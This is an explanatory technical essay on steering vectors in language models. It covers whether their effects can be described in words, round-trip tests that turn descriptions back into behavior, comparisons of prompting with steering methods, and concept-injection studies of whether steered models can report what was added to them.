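# Putting steering vectors into words: a test of whether their targets can be described

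## What is a steering vector, and what would make its target ineffable?

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal state while the model generates text, in order to change how it behaves. It can have the effect of a written instruction, such as making a chatbot more formal or less inclined to flatter, without adding any words to the prompt. This is appealing partly because some behaviors seem easy to show but hard to state, and a vector made from examples seems to avoid the need to describe them. Whether such a behavior is really beyond words depends on whether anyone can get a description from the vector that has the same effect when used as an ordinary prompt.

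### From activations to a vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, often thousands of them, and it passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write each layer's work as two additions:

h̃ = h + Attention(h and the activations before it)

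h(next layer) = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each position separately. Since both steps only add to what is already there, researchers call the running total the residual stream. The total after the last layer sets the probabilities for the next token.

Steering is one more addition to the same total. At a chosen layer, the person steering the model replaces each activation h with

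h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The vector stays the same whatever the prompt is. Many methods apply it at every generated token, though Zhu and Zhu found that a short burst starting at the last prompt token, sometimes on that token alone, often keeps much of the behavioral control.

The simplest recipe for v is a difference of means. To make a vector for answering in German, one runs the model on a set of questions with German answers and on the same questions with English answers, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

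v = mean(h with the behavior) − mean(h without it)

Anything the two groups share, such as the topics of the questions, largely cancels out. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), an averaged vector of this general kind made Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, show the German behavior on 67 percent of 30 prompts at strength 1 and 80 percent at strength 2.

Im and Li (2025) give a reason to prefer this method to more complex ones. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, they show that the mean of the differences is the constant shift that best moves the activations of unwanted answers to those of their wanted partners, measured by squared distance. The mean is the best single guess for a set of numbers for the same reason. In their multiple-choice tests on Llama-7B-Chat, this method also beat its rivals on all seven behaviors, with the strength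 tuned between 0.5 and 3 for each method. (A negative strength pushes the model the other way.) But the vector is best only on average over the examples used to compute it, and Im and Li point out that it may not suit every individual case.

### The target, the vector and the effect

Suppose the German answers in the example came from a customer-service archive and were short and stiffly polite, while the English ones were chatty. The vector's maker wanted only German, but the subtraction picks up German, brevity and stiffness together, because all three separate the two groups. The target, the vector and the effect are therefore distinct. The target is the behavior the maker had in mind, which is German. The vector is the list of numbers. The effect is what those numbers do to the model's outputs, which here would be to make them terse, formal German, and perhaps repetitive if the strength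 is too high.

Describing a steering vector means describing its effect. If a vector labeled "answers in German" also makes the answers brief and formal, someone who studied it without seeing the label and reported "brief, formal German" would describe the vector better than the label does, even though the report doesn't match the target. So a mismatch between a description and a label does not by itself show that the target can't be described. The description may be bad, or the vector may not produce the intended effect. Because the effect can change with the steering strength α, a description also needs to state the strength it applies to.

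### Concepts without words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, which gives a reason to expect that some effects can't be described. They treat human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, with some machine concepts outside the human set. They expect close study to reveal differences even in the overlap, so that a model's notion of sentiment, for example, is not quite ours. Their examples come from board games. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised top players, and people have yet to understand the general idea behind it. In chess, researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

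The gap also exists between human languages. Korean has the word "jeong", for which "affection" is a poor translation, and Dutch has "gezelligheid", a sociable coziness. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for machine concepts, as speakers do when they need a new word. In their method, a developer adds a new token to the model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding (the numbers the model looks up for that token) until it carries the concept. They expect the need for such words to grow, because a superhuman system by definition does things people don't yet know how to do. A later summary of the research, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, repeats that current human languages are "not up to the challenge".

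Even when a language has no word for a concept, its speakers may still be able to describe it in a sentence. The position paper explains jeong in a parenthesis as an affection that develops only over time, through experience, and that can mix love with hate. From this, a reader with no Korean learns a fair amount about jeong, probably enough to write a passable scene centered on it, though perhaps not enough to use the word as a native speaker would.

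Hewitt and colleagues anticipate the objection and concede that a natural-language description may be possible for any concept, though it might be long and cumbersome. They argue that new words are more economical, because someone without the word "house" would have to spell out the idea at every mention and could not build "houseboat" or "courthouse" from it. This is a good argument for coining words, but a much weaker one for thinking that a steering vector's target is beyond description, since a prompt has room for a paragraph and its author writes it once. The chess case shows that people can learn an alien concept, but it doesn't settle whether the concept can be described, because a player can learn a pattern without being able to put it into words.

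### Ineffability as a matter of degree

Linguists and philosophers had this dispute long before language models existed. In *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, Levinson and Majid (2014) set out the optimistic side. John Searle held that anything one can think, one can in principle say, and Eric Lenneberg held that languages differ in how they communicate, not in what they communicate. As evidence against this view, Levinson and Majid describe Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea that has no word for blue. A speaker can say that a thing looks like the shallow sea over sand, but this is less precise than a color word, because the listener must guess how shallow the sea is and whether the speaker means its color or perhaps its texture.

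They therefore treat ineffability as a matter of degree, and two of their measures carry over well to steering. One is efficiency, which covers how many words a description takes, how fast people produce it and how much they agree on it. The other is communication accuracy, which psychologists measured by having one person describe a color and another, the matcher, pick it out of an array. With a steering vector, the describer writes a text and an unsteered model acts as the matcher.

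Gäb (2020), in *Ineffability*, distinguishes weak from strong ineffability. Something is weakly ineffable if a given language has no sentence for it, and strongly ineffable if a mind lacks the concepts to create any sign for it. He also separates the ineffable from the false, since a claim that nobody can make truthfully may still be sayable. Similarly, a wrong description of a vector doesn't show that its target is ineffable, because a better description may exist.

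Put together, this gives a definition with four settings. A target is ineffable for a describer D and a model M, at length n and tolerance ε, if for every readable description d of at most n words that D can produce,

distance(behavior of M when prompted with d, target behavior) > ε

Changing any setting of the test can change whether a target counts as ineffable. A small model reporting on its own altered state may fail to describe a target that an analyst could describe after reading a thousand of the model's outputs. A description may also succeed with a limit of two hundred words but not with a limit of ten.

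Tolerance matters most for the claim that no text can do what a vector does, because that claim has been proved at zero tolerance, where the match must be exact. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask whether any prompt could produce exactly the activations that steering produces. Prompts are strings of discrete tokens, so the activations they can reach form a countable set of isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector moves the model off one of those points, and the probability of landing on another is zero. The proof writes the squared gap between a steered and an unsteered activation as a smooth, real-analytic function of the model's parameters. A real-analytic function is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere, and the paper constructs cases where this one is not zero. The result covers difference-of-means vectors. Even if a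 vector is designed to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

This argument doesn't show that a steering vector's target is ineffable, because it works at any nonzero strength, including one too weak to change a single word of the output. A description only needs to produce similar behavior, and Mishra and colleagues accept that a prompt may do this by a different internal route. They also leave open how close a prompt can come to the steered activations.

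Zhu and Zhu prove that, for a single attention head, shifting one existing token's activation can exactly reproduce the output that an added prompt token would have caused. The result holds when the surrounding activations are fixed and the head's weights meet a mild condition. Because the proof starts from a prompt and finds a matching shift, it doesn't guarantee that a given shift has a matching prompt, which is what describing a steering vector requires.

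### Four ways for a description to be missing

When no good description turns up, at least four different situations could lie behind it.

In the plainest case, no text anyone could type, sensible or not, brings the unsteered model within tolerance of the behavior. People usually mean this when they call a target ineffable, and it is the hardest case to establish because nobody can try every text.

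It could also be that only unreadable text works. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) replaced many ordinary prompts with unintelligible ones that elicited similar behavior, and the replacements transferred between models. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that models given garbled versions of a passage kept 82.0 percent of their original accuracy on one set of simple questions and 61.6 percent on another set drawn from math problems. Both studies started from readable text, however, so a readable version existed in every case. They make it plausible that only gibberish would work for some vectors, but they don't give an example of one. There is also no sharp line between readable and unreadable text. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) found across six models that the last token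 of a machine-made prompt often makes sense and strongly affects the output, and that experts can identify the most influential tokens afterwards.

For other targets, readable text works, but the steered model cannot produce it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word, which is closely related to a steering vector, to make the small model Gemma-3-4B-IT overuse the word "like". The new word closed 103 percent of the gap between normal answers and the training examples, while the model's own description of it closed 32 percent. Yet any English speaker could state the behavior in one short sentence, and the researchers had produced their training examples by giving a stronger model an instruction of that sort. The failure here lies with the model that wrote the description, and a different describer might do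 better.

Last, a model can fail to act on readable text even when the text is accurate. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues told a Gemma model in plain English to keep its answer between 600 and 1,000 words, or between 400 and 600. It never complied on the instructions they tested. When they replaced the word "ensure" in that request with a trained token, many more answers met the limit. The request described the target correctly, but by the definition above the target is still ineffable relative to that model. A stronger model might follow the same sentence, so it makes little sense to call a target ineffable without naming the model that has to read the text.

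### Descriptions, demonstrations and trigger strings

All of this assumes that we can tell a description from other texts that happen to work. A description states what the vector does, while a demonstration quotes examples of the behavior and leaves the reader to work out what they have in common. Levinson and Majid make the same distinction when they imagine a Yélî Dnye speaker holding up a purple fruit and saying that something looks a bit like this. The gesture may convey the color, but it doesn't put the color into words.

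The distinction between describing a target and demonstrating it matters because the maker of a difference-of-means vector already has a demonstration in the examples used to compute it. If pasting those examples into a prompt counted as describing the target, very few targets would be ineffable. How well a demonstration works also depends on the model reading it. Hewitt and colleagues report that, with ten examples in the prompt, Gemini-2.5-Pro picked up the trained-word concepts quite well, while Gemma-3-4B-IT fell far short of what the trained words achieved.

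A trigger string causes the behavior without describing it. It can be gibberish or an ordinary English word. When the same researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word they had trained to produce one-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". They then asked the model to "give me a lack answer", with no trained word in the prompt, and the average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, a separate and larger model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. A person who saw only that request would be unlikely to guess that it makes answers shorter.

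That suggests a rough test for a description. Someone who reads the text without seeing any outputs should be able to predict how the model's behavior will change. Real prompts often combine an instruction with a couple of quoted samples and an odd word that happens to help. Rerunning the prompt without the samples and the odd word shows how much of the effect the instruction produces on its own.

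## How can one test whether a description captures a vector?

Asking a person to predict a model's outputs from a description is a useful first check, but the result depends on that person's imagination. A more direct test is to give the model the description as an instruction, without adding the vector. If the description captures what the vector does, the model should behave much as it does when steered. This round-trip test goes from a vector to words and from the words back to behavior. It compares outputs rather than activations because Mishra and colleagues proved that prompts almost surely never reproduce steered activations exactly.

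### The round trip

The test uses one model, one vector at one strength, and two separate sets of ordinary prompts.

1. Run the model on the first set, with the vector and without it.
2. Obtain a description of the vector, from the steered model or from another reader. A reader who works from outputs sees only answers to the first set.
3. Remove the vector.
4. Put the description in front of each prompt in the second set, worded as an instruction, and generate answers.
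5. Generate answers to the second set under two more conditions: with the vector but no description, and with neither.
6. Score all three groups of answers on the same scale and compare them.

The second set of prompts is there to catch descriptions that fit only the prompts the describer saw. If the first set happens to contain mostly cooking questions, a describer may report that the vector makes the model talk about food, and the mistake will show up on new prompts. The prompts also shouldn't invite the behavior, since any model will talk about autonomy when asked about making one's own choices. For this reason, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, had a language model rewrite their benchmark's questions to point away from the target.

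The simplest summary of the result is the gap closed:

gap closed = (prompted score − base score) / (steered score − base score)

The base score is the model's score with neither the vector nor the description. Hewitt and colleagues use nearly the same formula in their plug-in evaluation of trained words, but they replace the steered score with the score of the training examples.

In an invented example, a judge rates answers for formality from 0 to 100. The unsteered model scores 10, the steered model 70, and the model given the description 52. The description therefore closes (52 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 42/60, or 70 percent, of the gap. With a description of an unrelated vector, the model scores 22, which closes 12/60, or 20 percent. Perhaps any instruction about how to write makes this model a little more formal. So only about 50 of the 70 percentage points are specific to the original description.

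The ratio exceeds 100 percent when the description has a stronger effect than the vector, and falls below zero when the description moves the score in the wrong direction. It is unstable when the vector has little effect. If the steered score were 14 instead of 70, a two-point change in the prompted score would move the ratio by 50 percentage points, so it helps to report the three raw scores next to the ratio.

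### Why a matching average is weak evidence

Suppose the 70 percent came from ten prompts, and the vector raised each of them from 10 to 70. The description might have raised each of them to 52, which would mean it is too weak everywhere. Or it might have matched the vector on seven prompts and left the other three at 10, which also averages 52. Those three may share something, such as being requests for code, that a better description would mention. Comparing the conditions prompt by prompt shows which of these happened.

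An average on one scale also says nothing about what else changed. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, met this problem when they measured whether models rewrite a text by the amount a user asks for. They treat each text as a point in a space with one axis per attribute, such as formality or length, and split the error in two. Their measures carry over to the round trip if the unsteered model is the start, the steered model the goal, and the prompted model the place where the description arrives:

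miscalibration = (shortfall or excess along the line from start to goal) / (distance from start to goal)

side effects = (distance off that line) / (distance from start to arrival)

Suppose the vector in the invented example changes only formality, while the description also makes answers 40 points shorter on a comparable scale. The description closes 42 points, or 70 percent, of the 60-point formality gap, so miscalibration is the remaining 18/60, or 0.30. The total movement is √(42² + 40²) ≈ 58 points, and much of it is in length, which the vector doesn't change, so the side-effect score is 40/58, or 0.69.

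Some of that may be due to the model. Even Llama-3.3-70B, the best model in Chang and colleagues' main results, had a median side-effect score of 0.718 when it followed plain requests such as "make this more formal". A model following a correct description will often make unrequested changes too. But the vector's own side effects, such as the terseness of the German answers in the earlier example, are part of the goal.

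A further measure uses the text of the steered answers and needs no judge. The tester feeds each steered answer y back to the unsteered model, once after the prompt alone and once after the description and the prompt, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

gain = log p(y | description, prompt) − log p(y | prompt)

A positive gain means that the description makes the steered answers more probable under the model. A vague description can also produce some gain by making many kinds of answer more likely, including the steered kind. To catch such descriptions, one can run the measure in reverse and check how probable the prompted answers are under the steered model.

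The strictest comparison is to train a classifier on some of the steered and prompted answers, then have it predict which set each remaining answer came from. If it does no better than chance, it has found no difference. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a related test that needs no training. It pools the two sets, measures how far apart they are, and checks whether randomly relabeled sets are equally far apart. The paper warns that finding no difference does not show that the two distributions are identical, because the test detects only what its similarity score measures. One remedy is to try the test first on sets known to differ. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this with a model and altered copies of it, including a fine-tuned copy and a watermarked one.

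With enough samples, though, a good classifier will separate almost any two interventions, including two wordings of the same instruction. The difference between paraphrases can therefore serve as a baseline. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses a baseline of this kind for activations, measuring how far apart a model's activations lie when different instructions ask for the same trait. A baseline computed from answers can set the tolerance ε in the definition of an ineffable target. If the steered and prompted answers are no easier to tell apart than answers to two paraphrases, it would be unreasonable to expect a closer match from the description.

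### Controls

The borrowed description in the invented example is one control, and it works best with a collection of vectors. The tester scores every description on every vector and checks whether each description does best on its own vector. This test is harder to pass when the collection includes similar vectors. A description of a politeness vector, for example, will probably close much of the gap for a formality vector, and the difference between its scores on the two vectors shows how finely the words distinguish them.

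Random vectors can help show whether the describer is guessing. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make random vectors by shuffling which training examples count as showing the behavior before they average and subtract. The resulting vector is computed in the same way as a real one but has no consistent concept behind it. If the describer confidently reports "formal and polite" for such a vector, it is probably guessing, and its correct answers for other vectors are weaker evidence that it can describe them. The random vector should have the same length as the real one, so that it also shows how much adding any vector of that length disturbs the model.

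Vectors with a known verbal target serve as positive controls, without which a low score for a vector with an unknown target is hard to interpret. One can instruct a model to be formal, record its activations, compute how they differ from the activations in an uninstructed run, and then hide the instruction from the describer. The hidden instruction shows how much words can achieve in this model. If it closes 90 percent of the gap and the recovered description closes 10, the describer failed. If the instruction closes only 60 percent, a recovered description that closes 55 is nearly as good as the original.

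The test also needs to cover several steering strengths. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that results are sensitive to the strength, and that makers of vectors usually have to choose it separately for each one. They also note that a vector acting on every token can harm the quality of the text even at a carefully chosen strength. A description of the behavior usually won't reproduce broken sentences, and it shouldn't, so the comparison is fairest at a strength where the steered model still writes well.

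Where possible, different models should describe the vector, act on the description and judge the answers. A model can write a word that works on itself for reasons no reader would guess, as Hewitt and colleagues found with "lack", which makes models answer briefly. The score alone won't reveal this. The description has to be tested on the model that was steered with the vector, but testing it on a second model can show whether the words convey the same meaning there. The judge should not know which answers came from the vector. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the training examples and the steering prompts, two Gemma models act on them, and GPT-4o-mini scores the answers.

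### How prompts and vectors compare

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of prompting and steering vectors. The researchers took 500 concepts, each with a short verbal label, and tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. To test prompting, they had a language model turn each label into an instruction. To test the vectors, they tried 14 steering strengths on half of the test instructions and scored the best one on the other half.

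A judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge scores zero if it ignores the question. Prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering vectors, which the researchers trained with a new method called ReFT-r1, averaged 0.543, and difference-of-means vectors averaged 0.239. Vectors from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many candidate features, averaged 0.165.

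Poor labels explain part of that last figure. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labeled the autoencoder features with their own procedure and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. A vector with a coherent effect scores badly on such a test if its label omits that effect.

AxBench shows that words are an effective way to control a model when the target is originally defined in words. It can't show that every vector has a description, because each of its 500 targets came with one.

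Heyman and Vandeputte asked why prompts did better. They treat a prompt as a form of steering, which the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM* calls "a complex and hard-to-interpret one". For each token of an answer, they subtract the activation the model has without the instruction from the one it has with it:

Δ(token) = h(with the instruction) − h(without it)

A fixed steering vector could do the same job only if Δ pointed in one direction at every token and had the same size throughout. The sizes turn out to be very uneven. When an instruction made Llama-3.2-3B sycophantic, it shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. So the researchers trained vectors to imitate prompts, with a strength that depends on the current activation:

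h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here w and b are learned numbers that decide how strongly to push at each token.

The researchers compared methods on personality traits in the same model, at the level of coherence that prompting reached. Prompting scored 91.5 for the trait, and a difference-of-means vector at one layer scored 28.9. A one-layer vector trained to imitate the prompt scored 57.4 with a fixed strength and 66.8 with a varying one. When the researchers steered at every layer, both the fixed and the varying strength beat the prompt, scoring 95.8 and 92.5. Uneven timing is therefore a real difference between prompts and simple vectors, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the number of layers and the training matter at least as much.

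On AxBench, the varying method at every layer scored 1.120 on the larger Gemma model, while prompting scored 1.075. Yang and colleagues then compared 23 methods on a longer list of side effects, including losses in mathematics, knowledge and safety. No steering method had a stronger effect than the prompt without also having more side effects. Their results for 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, given as changes from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2, show this pattern.

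| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompt from a fixed template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Varying-strength vector at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Both prompts name the same concepts, but one has a noticeably larger effect, so a round-trip test with a single wording may underrate a correct description. The table also shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a close match to the vector. Relative to the difference-of-means vector, the prompt written by a language model closes about 305 percent of the gap. It conveys the concept very well, but its effect is far stronger than the vector's.

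Steering vectors barely capture some targets that are easy to state in words. Xu and colleagues tested targets at three levels of detail and scored the presence of each concept from 0 to 4. Across eight broad personality targets, such as expressing autonomy, difference-of-means vectors in Gemma-2-9B averaged 3.16, compared with 2.57 for plain prompts. For the narrowest personality targets, such as using the word "self-authored", the vectors averaged 0.05 and the prompts 2.87. Heyman and Vandeputte found a similar limit with formatting instructions. A single vector for "multiple sections" can't represent the number in a request for three sections.

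### Why an accurate description can overshoot or undershoot

An instruction competes with the model's habits, so it can have a weaker effect than steering even when it describes the target perfectly. Zhu and Zhu asked models to solve mathematics problems and give the final answer either in a LaTeX box or in plain text. Prompting worked well for the box, but steering gave stronger control over the plain-text format. The researchers suggest that the models already prefer boxes, so the instruction "Give the final answer in plain text" has to override a habit.

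Strength matters too, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a model of how. They treat the language model as holding a degree of belief that it should show a behavior. Text in the prompt adds evidence, a vector shifts the starting belief, and the two add up on the scale of log-odds:

log-odds of the behavior = starting log-odds + evidence from the text + shift from the vector

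The probability of the behavior is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. On yes-or-no questions about personality, this formula predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers at strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. Those experiments used example answers as the text, so applying the formula to descriptions is an extrapolation.

If it does apply, the same description can undershoot at one steering strength and overshoot at another. For example, if the starting log-odds are −4, the behavior appears 2 percent of the time. If the vector adds 10 and the description adds 8, both bring the behavior close to 100 percent, and the description closes 98 percent of the gap even though it is clearly weaker. If the vector's strength is then halved, so that it adds 5, the steered model shows the behavior 73 percent of the time, while the prompted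 model still shows it 98 percent of the time. The description now closes 135 percent of the gap, although neither its wording nor its accuracy as an account of the behavior has changed.

A tester can also vary the description's intensity, for example from "slightly formal" to "extremely formal", choosing the wording on the first set of prompts and scoring it on the second. This adjustment will be rough, because Chang and colleagues found that models often change their output by the wrong amount when given words like "slightly" and "much". If some level of intensity makes the outputs match at each steering strength, the original description had the right content but the wrong intensity. If the intensity matches but a classifier can still easily tell the two sets of answers apart, the description has probably left something out.

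## Can a steered model say what has been added to it?

A round-trip test needs a description of the vector to start from. The easiest way to get one is to add the vector to the model and ask the model what has changed, since it already writes English and the vector is acting on it while it answers. Researchers have tested how far such answers can be trusted by using vectors whose meaning they already know.

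### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran the best-known experiments of this kind, using Anthropic's Claude models, and called the method concept injection. For each of 50 random words, such as "bread" or "secrecy", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the activation on the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. The difference is a steering vector for that word.

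He then told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and that only some trials contain one. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. He kept the vector on from just before the question to the end of the answer. A judge model counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning it. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" can infer from its own text that something is pushing it toward bread.

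Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, was one of the two best in the tests and succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without a vector, it never claimed to detect one. The same vectors didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer is no, so its reports did depend on the injection. Most trials still failed. In one failure, with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

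Lindsey's success rate combines detection, which means reporting that something was added, with identification, which means naming it. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measured them separately:

detection rate = P(model reports an injection | vector added)

false positive rate = P(model reports an injection | no vector)

forced identification rate = P(model names the concept | vector added, answer begun for it)

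For the last of these, the researchers wrote the start of the answer, up to "The thought is about", and let the model finish. They tested 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, a Google model. It detected about 39 percent of injections with no false positives, and it named the concept about 58 percent of the time when the researchers had begun the answer. So the model could name some concepts it would not have reported noticing. Someone who only wants a description of a vector may do better not to ask first whether the model detects an injection.

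### Vectors with no known meaning

A vector for "bread" is easy to describe, so it is a poor test case for vectors whose targets seem hard to put into words. Lindsey also tried two kinds of vector that nobody knew how to describe. Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors only when they were much longer than concept vectors, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. The negatives of concept vectors worked about as well as the originals once he raised the strength. These negatives have no clear meaning, because each original is one word's activation minus the average for many words.

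When the model claimed to detect one of these vectors, the words it gave had no visible pattern and included "mirror", "water", "home", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness". Lindsey suspects that the model made them up, although he thinks the detection may have been genuine. Macar and colleagues' results make that combination plausible, because a model that responds to a vector in either direction can detect it without having a word for it. For 23.3 percent of the pairs they drew from easily detected concepts, Gemma reported an injection both when they added the difference between the two vectors and when they subtracted it.

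The model answers as fluently about a meaningless vector as about a meaningful one. This is the most relevant result for anyone with an undescribed vector, and it is discouraging. A round-trip test could still expose an invented answer, because a prompt about mirrors should reproduce the meaningless vector's effect no better than a prompt about Pennsylvania.

### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its usable answers and named the right concept in 13.9 percent. For Llama 3.1 405B, the peaks were 31.7 and 12.9 percent. Neither model reported an injection in the unsteered controls.

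When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Wrong guesses in both models tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the vector stood for. In Qwen's answers they appeared about 12 words in, earlier than correct names did. When the researchers switched the vector off at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept far less often for vectors added in the middle and later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual without identifying it, and that correct names appear because the vector continues to influence which words the model produces.

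Macar and colleagues found a similar split inside Gemma. "Gate" features promote the answer "No" by default. Many other features respond to the added vector and suppress the gates, which allows the model to output "Yes". When the researchers reset the top gates to their unsteered values during a steered run, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent, while forced identification fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. Detection and identification therefore depend on largely different parts of the network.

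*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. The researchers added the vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier turn of fixed text, then removed it and asked the model whether a vector had been added. The vector could then affect the answer only through the stored activations from the earlier turn. At first the model almost never said yes. After the researchers gave it a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent with an injection, compared with 0.8 percent without one.

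The researchers also gave the model a list of nine concepts to choose from. With the most favorable of 24 prompts, it picked "programming" correctly 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but it never picked "cats" or "bread" correctly. These figures overstate how well the model can describe what was added, because the researchers read its choices from layer 62 of 64, before the signal weakens in the final layers. A list also helps only if someone has already thought of the right concept.

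Other studies test whether a model can tell where a vector was added. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that yes-or-no detection in Llama-3.1-8B came entirely from a general shift toward "yes". But the same model identified, with up to 88 percent accuracy, which of ten sentences had received the vector. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added a vector at one of ten token positions and scored only the first token of the answer, so that the model couldn't draw on text it had already written. Three models averaged between 44 and 66 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A small group of attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported.

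A model may need very little self-knowledge to find which sentence was altered. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of OLMo 3 32B. It found the altered sentence 99.1 percent of the time, compared with 89.6 percent for the model's own answers. A classifier did better than chance even on a network with random, untrained weights. Identifying the altered sentence also doesn't describe the vector, and the person who added the vector already knows where it went.

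Even when a model correctly says that a thought was injected, its answer may have little to do with its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but added no vector. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often still reported an injected thought. The models couldn't distinguish this prompt from an added vector even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer.

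### When the vector supplies the word

A vector for "cat" makes a model more likely to say "cat" in answer to almost any question, including what has been added to it. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model has examined its own state. Lindsey's rule that the model must say yes before it names the concept removes only part of this problem, because the vector can still supply the word after the yes.

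Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, measured how often this happens in models that take both images and text. They showed each model a plain gray image and asked what it saw, whether it had received an injected thought, and what the thought was. They added a concept vector while the model answered. As a steering-only baseline, they added the same vector but asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning thoughts or injections. If the model names the concept just as often in the baseline, ordinary steering is enough to explain its success.

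| Model | Reported an injection (% of trials) | Reported it and named the concept | Named the concept in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 31.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 0.7 | 21.3 |

Qwen3-VL-8B reported most injections but could name almost none of them. Only Gemma named more concepts when asked about its thoughts than in the baseline. (A sixth model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, didn't follow the baseline's instructions.) The comparison is slightly biased against the models, because the middle score also requires a "yes" and doesn't count a trial if the model reports seeing the concept in the image. This makes Gemma's lead more convincing, but the lead is fragile. Gemma's success rate fell to zero when the researchers asked about the injection before asking what the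 model saw.

When a steered model names the added concept only because the vector makes that word more likely, the answer isn't evidence of introspection, but it can still be a useful description. The word "cat" describes the vector equally well whether it comes from self-examination or from a push on the next token, and the round-trip test scores the words regardless of their source. Qwen3.5-4B's answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. It almost never named the concept when asked about an injected thought, but it did so in about a fifth of trials when asked for any word at all.

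A describer can leave the vector on, ask for a word many times, and count which words come up more often than without it. Running the same count under random vectors would help catch default answers like "apple". The remaining words are candidates to test as prompts. Some will only be associated with the target, as "whiskers" is with cats, and a round trip can help identify them.

### Asking what the model sees

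The same idea works on images, where the question can be more natural because the model only has to describe a picture, without detecting that anything was changed. A vision-language model has an encoder that turns a picture into activations and a language model that reads them. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained sparse autoencoders on such encoders to obtain thousands of candidate features. They then gave the encoder a blank white image, added one feature's vector at every position, and asked the language model what was in the image.

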